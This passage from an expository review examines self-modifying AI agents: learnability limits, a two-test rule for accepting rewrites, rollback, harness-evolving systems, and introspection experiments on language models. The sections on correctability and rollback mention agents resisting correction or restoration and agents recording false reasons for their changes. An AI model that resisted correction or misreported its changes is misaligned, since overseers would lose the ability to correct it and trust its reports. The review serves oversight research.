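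Wang and colleagues ask when the agent can learn without knowing how its data are distributed. This requires a single sample size that is large enough, under any distribution, for the agent to come close to the best rule in its class with high probability. They take the union of all the model classes the agent could reach by rewriting itself, and prove that the agent can learn this union in the required sense if and only if the union has finite VC dimension.

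If the VC dimension is a finite number *K*, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the error of every rule in the combined class on *m* training examples is within about

√((*K* + log(1/*δ*))/*m*)

of its true error, up to a constant factor. The agent can then choose the rule with the lowest training error and come within about twice that distance of the best rule. The limit applies to all reachable rules at once, so the number of rewrites doesn't matter.

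If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any sample size *m* there are 2*m* cases that the combined class can label in every possible way. Suppose all of them are equally common and coin flips decide their labels. The agent sees at most half of the cases in a sample of *m* and can only guess the labels of the rest. It will be wrong at least a quarter of the time on average, even though one of its reachable rules fits every case perfectly. Since this holds for every *m*, no sample size is enough for every distribution.

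The earlier version of the theorem limited each model class separately, which is not enough. Suppose each version of an agent has a model class containing one fixed rule. Each class then has VC dimension zero, but if the agent can reach a version for every possible rule, the combined class has infinite VC dimension.

Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that would cross the boundary. It makes any change that it can prove will immediately raise its utility, and its utility rewards both a good fit to its data and greater capacity. If it can always find a change that raises capacity without worsening the fit, it will keep making such changes forever. This result depends mainly on the reward for capacity, and an agent without that reward might stop.

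A resource-bounded agent can meet the theorem's condition fairly easily. A deterministic agent with *N* bits for all its code and memory has at most 2ᴺ states, so it can represent at most 2ᴺ rules, and the combined class has a VC dimension of at most *N*. Its capacity is therefore finite unless it can keep adding memory. But one gigabyte is 8 billion bits, and at that capacity the guarantee could require billions of examples. In practice, the agent needs a capacity limit suited to the amount of data it has.

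Too little memory can also prevent learning. Wang and colleagues give the example of finding a threshold among all the whole numbers, an easy task with a VC dimension of only 1. A machine with 1,000 internal states can end training in at most 1,000 different states, so for any 1,001 thresholds, there are at least two that it can't distinguish. A rewrite that moved the agent to such a machine would make the task unlearnable.

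### The Two-Gate rule

To keep an agent on the safe side of the boundary, Wang and colleagues propose accepting a rewrite only if it passes two tests:

- **Validation:** The new version's error on separate validation data must be lower by at least 2*ε*ᵥ + *τ*. Here *ε*ᵥ is the largest likely gap between validation error and true error, and *τ* is a margin that the designer chooses.
- **Capacity:** The new model class must lie inside a fixed family of rules with a limited VC dimension.

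For example, suppose *ε*ᵥ is 2 percentage points and *τ* is 1. If the old version has a validation error of 20%, the new one must reach 15% or less. The old version's true error is then at least 18% and the new one's at most 17%, so the rewrite lowers the true error by at least 1 point. With high probability, this holds for every rewrite the agent accepts, so small losses can't build up. An agent that starts with a true error of 20% can therefore make at most 20 such rewrites.

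The rule also excludes many real improvements. In the example, the agent can never accept a rewrite that lowers its true error by less than 1 point, even if 50 such rewrites together would be valuable. Quadrupling the validation data roughly halves *ε*ᵥ, which makes the first test easier to pass. The rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the best model class in the permitted family, only that it will do nearly as well as possible within the class where it stops.

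Wang and colleagues note that the part that applies the tests must either stay fixed or change only in ways that preserve the same limit on capacity. The designer must also choose the family of rules and the thresholds before looking at the validation data, or else validate on fresh data afterwards.

The earlier version of the paper reported experiments in which a learner without a capacity limit ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for one with a limit. The revised version reports no experiments. It acknowledges that large neural networks often learn much better than worst-case theory predicts, so losing the guarantee doesn't mean an agent will fail.

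### When corrections stop working

In June 2026 the same researchers applied these ideas to human feedback in the position paper *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They call an agent teachable if it can still learn from corrections after any permitted series of rewrites. An agent could lose this ability while still behaving well. It might drop a concept that a correction depends on, give corrections less weight when it learns, or start rejecting rewrites that would make it easier to correct.

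Their learning theorem supports only part of this argument. An agent with too much capacity could treat a correction as an isolated exception and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. But dropping a concept makes the model class smaller, and a smaller class is never harder to learn in the theorem's sense. For example, if the van program merges the bridge with several nearby streets, it can no longer represent a correction that applies only to the bridge, but it may still learn the best rule in its reduced class.

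The paper includes a small experiment on an artificial classification task. One learner stopped training at a fixed limit on its total step size, and another trained 2.4 times as much. Both then received the same limited set of corrections.

| Measure | Stopped at the limit | Trained for longer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before correction | 0.917 ± 0.004 | 0.915 ± 0.005 |
| Gap between test loss and training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
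| Accuracy gained from correction | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |

The longer-trained learner gained slightly less from the corrections, but the difference is much smaller than the spread of the results. Neither learner chose its own rewrites, so the experiment tests extra training more than self-modification. The researchers present it as an illustration, not as evidence about large systems.

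A more useful proposal in the paper is to test teachability directly by giving an agent a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes in new cases. Rewrites that reduce this response too much would be rejected, and the paper accepts that keeping an agent correctable may lower its performance.

### Where self-knowledge comes in

These results concern performance and learning, not how much an agent knows about itself. An agent could understand every line of a successor that will fail after step 44 and still accept it, because it values the loss at less than 1%. An agent whose capacity grows without limit could keep a perfect record of that growth. The results are relevant to self-transparency only if poor self-knowledge causes the errors or hides them.

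An agent with poor self-knowledge can make errors because it can't predict what a rewrite will do. If it misjudges the value of each option by up to 0.005, it may choose one that is 0.01 worse than the best, which is the error in the example above. The ignorant agent is an extreme case, since it chooses as if rewriting its policy would not affect its later actions. But Everitt and colleagues point out that even an agent with an accurate model of self-modification could fail to use that model when calculating the value of its options.

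*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* raises but does not answer the question of whether an agent that knew the size of its own errors would be more reluctant to rewrite itself. It notes that the agent's reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors.

Poor self-knowledge can also hide a slow decline. Suppose each weekly rewrite makes the van's trips 0.1% longer. A comparison with the previous week's planner would probably miss this amid normal variation in traffic, but after five years the trips would be about 30% longer. A program that had kept its first planner could find the problem by running the first and current planners on the same trips. The Two-Gate rule also depends on the agent knowing its history. If the agent has forgotten which data it used to set its thresholds, it can't tell whether its validation data are still suitable.

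In these cases, better self-knowledge would improve the agent's long-run performance. So even where errors build up, the theorems don't show that capability and self-knowledge conflict.

### How likely is the worst case?

The worst cases may be rare. An *ε*-optimizer is allowed to choose a successor that fails after 44 steps, but it doesn't have to, and many other successors may be just as acceptable. Random errors also partly cancel out. Suppose 10,000 rewrites each change an agent's performance by 0.01 percentage points. If every change lowers performance, the total loss is 100 points, but if each is equally likely to raise or lower it, the typical net change is about 1 point.

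But random errors don't always cancel. The bounded-rationality paper describes an environment where random errors in the utility function lead to an expected loss of a quarter of the worst case. It has no similar result for errors in choosing, which it recommends studying with probabilistic models. Selection can also introduce a bias, because an agent that tries many rewrites and keeps the one with the best test score will tend to pick one that was lucky on the test. And if a hostile party can propose rewrites, it can look for the worst one the agent would accept, so a worst-case limit is much more relevant than an average.

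More practically, a supervisor could restore an earlier version of the agent from a checkpoint. The theorem on exponential loss assumes that nobody corrects the agent. In the paper's chain of policies, restoring the first policy every 44 steps would prevent the loss entirely, because each restored policy starts another run of 44 good ones. The paper also proves that restoring the first policy can lower the expected value by at most *ε* if that policy is still an *ε*-optimizer in the new situation, while the possible gain is much larger.

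That condition may fail if the world has changed since the agent saved the checkpoint. An old planner may have no record of a new road, for example, so the agent should keep its observations when it restores old code. Someone also has to notice the decline, and restoring the program doesn't undo what it has already done in the world. Finally, the agent can't be the only one in charge of rollback. The 45th policy in the chain has no reason to restore the first, and a realistic agent with a mistaken goal would resist a return to a version with a different one. Rollback therefore works best when the agent can't rewrite the saved versions or the rule for restoring them.

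## What have self-modifying software agents shown?

Most self-modifying software agents today keep the same language model and change only the harness, the software around it. A few also change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. What an agent can still find out about itself depends on which part it changed.

| What the agent changes | What it can read afterwards | What it can easily lose |
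|---|---|---|
| Harness code and tools | The new program | The old program and the reason for the change |
| Prompt or self-description | The new instructions | The old wording |
| Memory | The entries it kept | The experiences behind them |
| Weights | At most a file of numbers | Any direct view of what the training changed |

An agent can avoid most of these losses by saving notes and old versions of itself. A copy of its old weights lets it run its predecessor again, but comparing billions of old and new weights doesn't explain why the predecessor acted differently.

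Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides an agent into five layers and judges how well a human supervisor can observe each one:

- **Pretraining:** only indirectly, through behaviour.
- **Alignment training:** also only through behaviour.
- **Self-description:** very well, since anyone can read the text and compare versions.
- **Memory:** moderately well, since a reader can see the entries but not how strongly they affect decisions.
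- **Changes to weights while the agent is in use:** very poorly.

Tallam argues that the layers with the most influence on behaviour are the hardest to observe. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but one result fits it. In a survey of self-modifying agents, Zhou's *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that SIA scored 50.0% on a legal benchmark when it could change only its harness, and 70.1% when it could also change its weights, the part that is hardest to read.

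### Raw records against summaries

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) directly compared raw records with summaries. They had a coding agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6, repeatedly rewrite the harness of another model, GPT-OSS-120B. That model had to classify texts after seeing labelled examples, for instance by predicting criminal charges from case descriptions. In every condition, the coding agent could read the code and scores of all earlier harnesses, and the conditions differed only in what else it could read.

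| Also available to the coding agent | Median accuracy of its harnesses | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Summaries by a language model | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Raw records of each run | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The summaries hardly helped, while the raw records raised median accuracy by about 15 percentage points. This is probably because a choice about what to store can cause a failure many steps later, and whoever writes the summary doesn't yet know which detail will explain the failure. The count of heads similarly omits the order of the flips, which an agent may later need.

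This is the clearest evidence that access to raw records improves performance, but it comes from one kind of task and one way of writing summaries. The agent with raw records also had far more text to work with. It was improving another model's harness, so the experiment shows that raw records help an agent improve another system, but not that they give an agent knowledge of itself.

In the largest setting that Lee and colleagues studied, evaluating one harness produced records of up to 10 million tokens (short pieces of text). A typical run evaluates about 60 harnesses, so it could produce 600 million tokens, or about 2.4 gigabytes at four characters per token. That is easy to store but far too much for the coding agent to read at once, so it searched the files for what it needed. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round.

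In the final classification test, the harness this search produced added 11,400 tokens to the model's context, the text the model reads before answering, and reached 48.6% accuracy. A rival method called ACE added 50,800 tokens and reached 40.9%. An agent can therefore act on a short summary and still benefit from a long archive when it redesigns itself.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced ACE, describes a summary that failed badly on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps such as email. The agent used a method called Dynamic Cheatsheet, and a language model rewrote all its accumulated notes at every step.

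| Stage | Length of notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without notes | None | 63.7% |
| Step 60 | 18,282 tokens | 66.7% |
| Step 61 | 122 tokens | 57.1% |

In one rewrite, the notes became 150 times shorter, and the agent did worse than if it had never taken any. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this context collapse. This single case doesn't show how often such collapses happen. Unlike the slow accumulation in premise 5, the damage came from one bad rewrite, and an agent with a copy of the notes from step 60 could have undone it.

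ACE prevents such collapses by storing each lesson as a separate entry, with counters for how often it helped or harmed. A language model proposes small changes, and ordinary code merges them into the list, so no single rewrite can replace everything. ACE outperformed strong baselines by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones, and cut adaptation time by 86.9%. But each entry is still a summary, and the counters record how well a lesson worked, not where it came from.

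Researchers disagree about how much an agent should read while it works. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that language models do better with long, detailed notes and can pick out what matters. *GenericAgent* (2026) argues that irrelevant text competes for a model's attention and would remain a problem even if the model could read texts of any length. Both views allow keeping the originals, since the disagreement is about what belongs in the working context.

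### An archive of earlier versions

Researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps earlier versions in an archive. Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it relies on tests instead of proofs. Zhou summarizes its method:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions that perform well and have few children.
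2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code.
3. The new version takes a test in stages of 10, 50 and 200 tasks.

After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, up from 20% at the start. A greedy variant without open-ended exploration reached only 39.7%. Some of the most important innovations came through intermediate versions that performed worse than others, so an agent that deleted its weaker versions would have lost those innovations.

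The archive preserves each version's code and ancestry, which make up a large part of an agent's history. The comparison with the greedy variant shows that returning to old versions is useful, but it doesn't show that understanding them is, because a program could return to an old version based on its score without understanding why it worked.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system, uses this history to judge a version by how well its descendants perform, because a good coder may still produce poor successors. According to Zhou, its estimates of a version's potential to produce good successors had a correlation of 0.78 with the actual values, compared with 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The agent thus gets useful knowledge about successors from records rather than from reading code. Performance improved only slightly, from 53.3% to 56.7% on a set of 60 tasks, or two more tasks solved.

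Group-Evolving Agents share code changes and logs between lineages. They solved 71.0% of problems on another version of SWE-bench and repaired faults in their own framework in 1.4 rounds, compared with 56.7% and 5 rounds for the Darwin Gödel Machine. HyperAgents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes their changes. They developed lasting memory and ways to track their own performance, although nobody had specified either. This suggests that some self-knowledge is worth the resources it uses, even for an agent that pursues only task performance.

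*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, an agent that relies much more on reading code. ELITE looks for limitations in its own source code and writes several separate improvements. It then compares the resulting programs, decides which changes work well together, and combines them into one successor. It keeps a short history of earlier changes and the reasons for them. Simple checks ensure that the new program runs, but the agent never tries a new version on benchmark tasks during this process.

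| Agent | Score on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks | Time spent evolving, relative to ELITE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 60.0% | None |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 1 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 8.8 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 3.2 |

ELITE and the best agent differed by fewer than two tasks out of 60. So an agent that reads its own code can make good decisions about its successor without seeing it work. But performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the checks that filter out invalid programs, so reading alone wasn't enough. They measured how well the successors worked, not whether the agent's stated reasons were correct.

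### Restoring the description but not the behaviour

An agent that keeps its old self-description can restore it at any time, but doing so may not bring back its old behaviour. Tallam tested this with GPT-4.1 mini. The original description told the agent to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty, while an edited one told it to be concise and decisive. In a training phase with the edited description, users rewarded speed and confidence, and the agent chose which of these interactions to store in memory. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memory in place.

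A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored the agent's answers to five difficult tasks, such as how to handle a suspicious payment.

| Description | Memory from training | Decisive style | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | No | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Yes | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Tallam's hysteresis ratio is the share of a behavioural change that remains after someone restores one layer of the agent:

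(restored − original)/(edited with memory − original) = (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

A ratio of 0 would mean the old behaviour had fully returned, and a ratio of 1 would mean restoring the description had no effect. About two thirds of the shift towards decisive answers remained.

An agent that relied only on its restored description would have been wrong about how it behaves, but the reason was still in its memory as readable text. The experiment therefore shows that one part of an agent can give a false picture of the whole. It does not show that the agent had lost the information it needed to correct that picture. No one asked the agent to predict or explain its own behaviour.

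Tallam calls the experiment preliminary because it used one model family and five tasks. It also had no control agent that kept the careful description through the same training. Users' preference for quick answers might have made such an agent decisive too.

In a follow-up pilot, Tallam collected 240 answers from two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks and three repetitions. Instead of asking another model to score the answers, Tallam measured how far each one differed in meaning from the original agent's. The average ratios were 0.78 and 0.80. But restoring the description while keeping the memory changed the answers about as much as editing the description without adding memory. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate a lasting effect of the agent's past from a general effect of adding text to its context.

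The pilot's design makes this problem worse. Its "memory" was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers that the models had not written. An agent that had never had the edited description would have received the same set, and the models keep nothing else between calls. The pilot's ratios therefore measure how the models respond to extra text and don't support the earlier figure of 0.68.

### Open history and compressed answers

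*Exo* lets an agent rewrite its harness while it works, but a protected layer records every message, tool call and version change. The agent can search this history, including the cost of each message, but can't alter or delete it. If a rewrite fails and the agent returns to older code, the record of the failure remains. A separate guardian must approve each new version, though by default it checks only that the program builds.

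In Zhou's system, a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, performs tasks, rewrites its harness, and rewrites the procedure it uses for rewriting. The code that runs this last step stays fixed. The model can query past runs, for example to find which kinds of change often made performance worse, but it receives a compact summary because, according to Zhou, full records would exceed its context and add noise. The system saves harnesses with their scores, a file of lessons, and a hypothesis for each round, including what would refute it. When it discards a version, it also discards the working notes from that attempt.

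| Test | Without self-modification | With self-modification |
|---|---|---|
| *Exo*: AppWorld, tasks passed | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| *Exo*: AppWorld, cost per task | $0.359 | $0.141 |
| *Exo*: faults in running services, median time to diagnose | 81 seconds | 53 seconds |
| *Exo*: faults in running services, cost per incident | $0.892 | $0.584 |
| Zhou: BabyAI, progress | 42.0% | 81.3% |
| Zhou: Crafter, progress | 11.6% | 44.6% |
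| Zhou: TextWorld, progress | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| Zhou: NetHack, progress | 0% | 0.2% |

The AppWorld costs in the table are for new tasks, after the agent had finished learning. Including the learning phase, the total cost still fell by 43%, from $57.36 to $32.70. In a game that required hours of combat training, the agent under *Exo* spent $0.31 in the first ten minutes, partly on building tools, while two other agents spent $0.12 and $0.16. By the end, it had spent $3.71, compared with $7.26 and $7.95 for the others. But on quests that offered little chance to reuse tools, it spent $0.28 per point, while the others spent $0.24 and $0.21. Zhou limits the main rewriting phase to five rounds of up to 80 steps but doesn't give its dollar cost.

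These figures can't show whether open history is better than summaries. The two systems used different models and tasks, and one mainly reduced costs while the other mainly raised scores. Neither study compared versions of the same agent that differed only in access to history. The control agent in *Exo* was instead unable to edit its harness, so the results don't test the paper's claim that such agents need visibility into their own behaviour.

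During the combat task, the agent changed its own context to include only four summaries of earlier turns and left older strategy in long-term memory. It still had its complete history, but found working more efficient without reading most of it. For this agent, abstraction was useful for acting, as premise 2 claims, and did not require deleting the full history.

An agent also has to be capable enough to use what it can read. With the weaker model GPT-5 mini, the agent made few edits and didn't reuse its tools on new AppWorld tasks. It passed 59% of tasks, compared with 55% for the control, at about the same total cost. Zhou reports that another self-modifying agent, Live-SWE-Agent, performed 68% worse in relative terms with the weak model GPT-5 Nano. These results are compatible with an introspection threshold, but the models may have failed only because they were poor at programming.

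### A log that someone can audit

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that ran for a single user for 23 days and did work on 19 of them. It recorded model calls, tool calls and decisions in append-only files. These logs took up 41.3 megabytes, or about 2.2 megabytes per working day, so a year of such work would take less than a gigabyte. At the start of each cycle, the agent received a short report on its own state, including the time, its recent success rate and any failures. By default, this report and other background information share about 2,000 tokens, and when space runs out, the system drops other material before the report.

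Brady selected five episodes in which the agent appeared to understand itself well. In one, it compared summary statistics with detailed records and traced an inconsistency to a fault in its own logging. In another, it discovered that its subordinate agents could send messages that looked like instructions from the user. Brady confirmed this fault and replaced the tool that caused it. The log had preserved those messages exactly, but they looked like ordinary user input, which shows that an unaltered log can still be wrong about who wrote a message.

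The agent's own statements are weak evidence of self-knowledge. Brady chose the five episodes from 98 log entries that matched certain keywords and did not check how often the agent's other diagnoses were wrong. In one episode, the agent said that when it inspects a running cycle, it can see everything except the moment of inspection. That is correct, but a fluent agent could say it without monitoring itself. Brady's account also dates the logging diagnosis to 15 March in one place and 28 March in another.

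### Do the agents know what their changes do?

Agentic Harness Engineering, another system in Zhou's survey, comes closest to measuring self-knowledge and capability together. A model edits a coding agent's harness and predicts the effects of each edit, and the system later checks the predictions. Over ten rounds, the agent's success rate on a test of command-line tasks rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. About 34% of the fixes the model predicted occurred, and it predicted about 51% of all the fixes that occurred, five times the rate expected by chance. It was much worse at predicting failures. Only about 12% of the failures it predicted occurred, twice the rate expected by chance.

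The agent therefore improved even though the model predicted poorly what its edits would break. But Zhou classifies that model as a stronger one outside the agent, so its predictions don't measure the agent's knowledge of itself. The results also don't show whether better predictions would have helped or hurt performance.

An agent can also record false reasons for its changes. Zhou reports that an agent that keeps every change that raises its average score will count about 60% of ineffective changes as improvements. Its records would then credit many useless changes with gains that were due to luck. A system called GSME guards against this by crediting a change only if the new code ran and the improvement passes a statistical test.

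Even the performance gains may owe less to self-modification than they appear to. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution*, as Zhou summarizes it, compared self-modifying agents with unmodified ones given the same amount of computing and feedback. The unmodified agents, which used theirs to make several attempts at each task, scored 72.3%, compared with 67.4% for the self-modifying agents. When both could use unit tests, which check parts of a program automatically, the scores were 86.0% and 75.8%. On new tasks, self-modification raised scores by only 0.6 points.

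None of these studies measures an agent's self-transparency alongside its capability. Researchers could measure both by giving copies of one agent the same budget, but giving some copies raw records of their past and others summaries. After each rewrite, they would test every copy on new tasks and ask it questions with known answers, such as which earlier version introduced a rule, what evidence supported it, and what would happen without it. They could then vary how much of the budget each copy uses for its records and see whether the copies that answer most accurately also do best on the tasks.

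## Do more capable neural networks know less about their own workings?

Agents that rewrite their harness usually leave the language model inside it unchanged, and they can't read that model the way they read code. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. As it processes a text, each of its layers computes another long list of numbers, called activations. The model has no direct access to its weights, so a true answer to a question about its own workings has to come from its activations, the text it is processing or something it learned in training. One argument for the trade-off is that as networks become more capable, the information in their activations gets harder for them to use.

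### More features than neurons

A feature is something a network represents, such as "this text is in French". A network with a separate neuron for each feature would be easy to read, but it could represent only as many features as it has neurons. A network can represent more features than it has neurons through superposition, in which each feature is a pattern across several neurons and the patterns overlap.

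Suppose two neurons store three features, A, B and C. Each feature is a pattern of two numbers, one per neuron, and the patterns point in directions 120 degrees apart. When several features are active, the neurons hold the sum of their patterns. To test for a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that feature's pattern and adds the results. If the total is above zero, the network treats the feature as active.

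| Active features | Values of the two neurons | Test for A | Test for B | Test for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test fails only when all three features are active, because their patterns cancel out. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, this happens in one in a million cases. With one neuron per feature, the network would have to leave out one feature and would miss it in the 1% of cases where it is active. Larger networks can gain much more, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

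But a single neuron is now hard to interpret by itself. A value of −0.5 in the first neuron could mean B or C. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) mentions superposition as one possible reason why transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are so hard for people to understand.

### Does superposition hide a network from itself?

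An online forum post turns superposition into an argument for the trade-off:

1. Denser superposition allows richer representations, so it goes with greater intelligence.
2. It also mixes functions together, so the network can't separate out its parts in order to model them.
3. If the network models itself repeatedly, its errors compound.
4. For a given size and training method, intelligence and self-modelling therefore compete.

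The post gives no measurements for any of these steps, and the second step confuses a researcher's access to a feature with the network's own access. A researcher who looks at the two neurons above has to discover the three directions, but the network's next layer already has the right weights and can test for A with a few multiplications. Superposition can therefore make a feature hard for people to find without making it hard for the network to use.

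A network may use a feature without being able to report it. For example, the next layer may respond to A even if no connection lets the model answer "A is active". The two values also contain no information about which weights produced them. So a network could have information about what it currently represents but not about how it works.

The post suggests that a model could write its entire state into its context and study it there. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer for each token, recording the state for a single token would take 131,072 tokens, even at one token per number. Processing those tokens would create a new state for each of them, so a model could record selected facts this way, but not its entire state.

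### What a readable network costs

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much capability a network loses when its structure becomes easier for people to understand. They trained transformers on Python code and forced most weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without making it fail, and counted the remaining connections. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well. One circuit for closing quotations had only nine connections. One of its neurons detected the opening mark, another detected its type, and a later part copied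 the type to the end.

The researchers could use such circuits to predict mistakes. In one model, the circuit that tracked nested lists averaged a signal over the whole text, so they expected a long list to dilute the signal and make the model close the list incorrectly. Long lists did cause this error, both in that model and in dense models of similar capability.

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the models easier to read but worse at predicting text. This is a measured tradeoff of the kind the weak reading describes. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights did better at both. It has more places to put those connections and fewer of them per neuron.

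The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable capability. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats this limit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in sparse models can be explained on their own, which is not true of dense models.

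This frontier is about how readable a model is to outsiders. None of these experiments asked a sparse model about its own circuits, and a model with nine readable connections may have no way to describe them. An agent with tools for inspecting its own model would probably benefit if that model were readable, but only in the way an outside researcher would.

### Can a model notice a change in its own activations?

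Because a model's statements about itself may only imitate what people write, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed the activations of Claude models, which the company Anthropic develops, and checked whether their answers matched the change. The method is called concept injection:

1. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The difference served as a pattern for "bread".
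2. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
3. On some trials, he added the pattern to the activations of one layer while the model answered.

A trial counted as a success only if the model's answer was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the injected word, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly released models never claimed to detect one, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

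The ability depended heavily on the strength of the injection and the wording of the prompt. The model often missed weak injections, and strong ones made it ramble about the concept. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, the model seemed aware of the injected concept in just 2 of 50 trials.

Later studies used models whose weights anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compared versions of the same model at different stages of training. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation and asked about them afterwards.

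| Model | Condition | Injections detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Best layer and strength, concept named | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | Best layer | 53.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Best layer | 31.7% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma3-27B | Before post-training | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Gemma3-27B | After post-training | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B | After post-training, refusal pattern removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
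| Qwen-32B | Ordinary prompt | 0.3% | Not given here |
| Qwen-32B | Prompt with a document on AI introspection | 39.9% | 0.6 points higher |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the studies used different layers, injection strengths and rules for counting a success. Comparisons within one model are more informative. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, Gemma reported injections just as often when there were none. Its reports began to distinguish the two cases only after post-training.

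Post-training may also teach models to deny having internal states. Gemma detected about six times as many injections when the researchers removed a pattern in its activations that is linked to refusing requests. Qwen-32B usually denied the injections, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found clear signs of them in its middle layers. These signs faded in the last few layers, yet the model reported many of the injections when it was given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. A low score therefore doesn't show that a network lacks the information.

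### What do the models detect?

A model may detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of injections but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. About three quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". If the model had partial access to the injected concept, one would expect its wrong guesses to resemble that concept, but they were mostly common, concrete words.

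Some of Qwen's positive answers also came from a general tendency to agree. At one setting, an injected Qwen claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its rate of detecting injections at the same layer, so this tendency does not explain all of its positive answers.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition that Lindsey's design lacked, in which they used the prompt to push a model towards a concept without injecting anything into its activations. Four open models often reported an injection anyway, even when told to distinguish prompting from injection. The models appear to have detected something unusual, whatever its source.

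Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which a model sees example sentences labelled according to its own activations and has to label new ones. A simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model or better, which suggests that the task doesn't require access to those activations. In one test, Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time and the classifier 50%. When the researchers used arbitrary labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than if they had always guessed the most common label.

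They argue that real introspection requires more than an accurate report. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold would be accurate, but it would not represent its own states as such. Self-transparency, as defined here, requires only that an agent can inspect itself and get true answers, so such a detector would contribute a little to it. But a model that attributes the effect of a prompt to an injection gives a false answer, which meets neither standard.

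### Do stronger models do better?

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, had the best results. Among the other seven, capability and performance were not strongly related. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found a clearer trend in small models. On a test of comparing the strengths of injections, Gemma models with about 2, 4 and 26 billion parameters scored about 85%, 90% and 95%.

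Other kinds of self-knowledge seem to improve with size. Zhang and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which larger models were better at judging whether their own answers were correct. This may be because larger models know more about the world rather than about themselves, since a model that knows more geography can also check its geography answers better.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), however, reports null results from tests on open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, and warns against using these results to estimate what frontier systems can report. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that models with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters did not report injected pain states.

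None of this suggests that stronger models are worse at answering such questions. But "knowing less" could also mean knowing a smaller share of what there is to know. If a model became ten times as complex and could answer twice as many questions about itself, it would know more about itself but a smaller share of the total. These experiments use the same few questions for every model, so they can't detect a decline in that share.

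### What can a model put into words?

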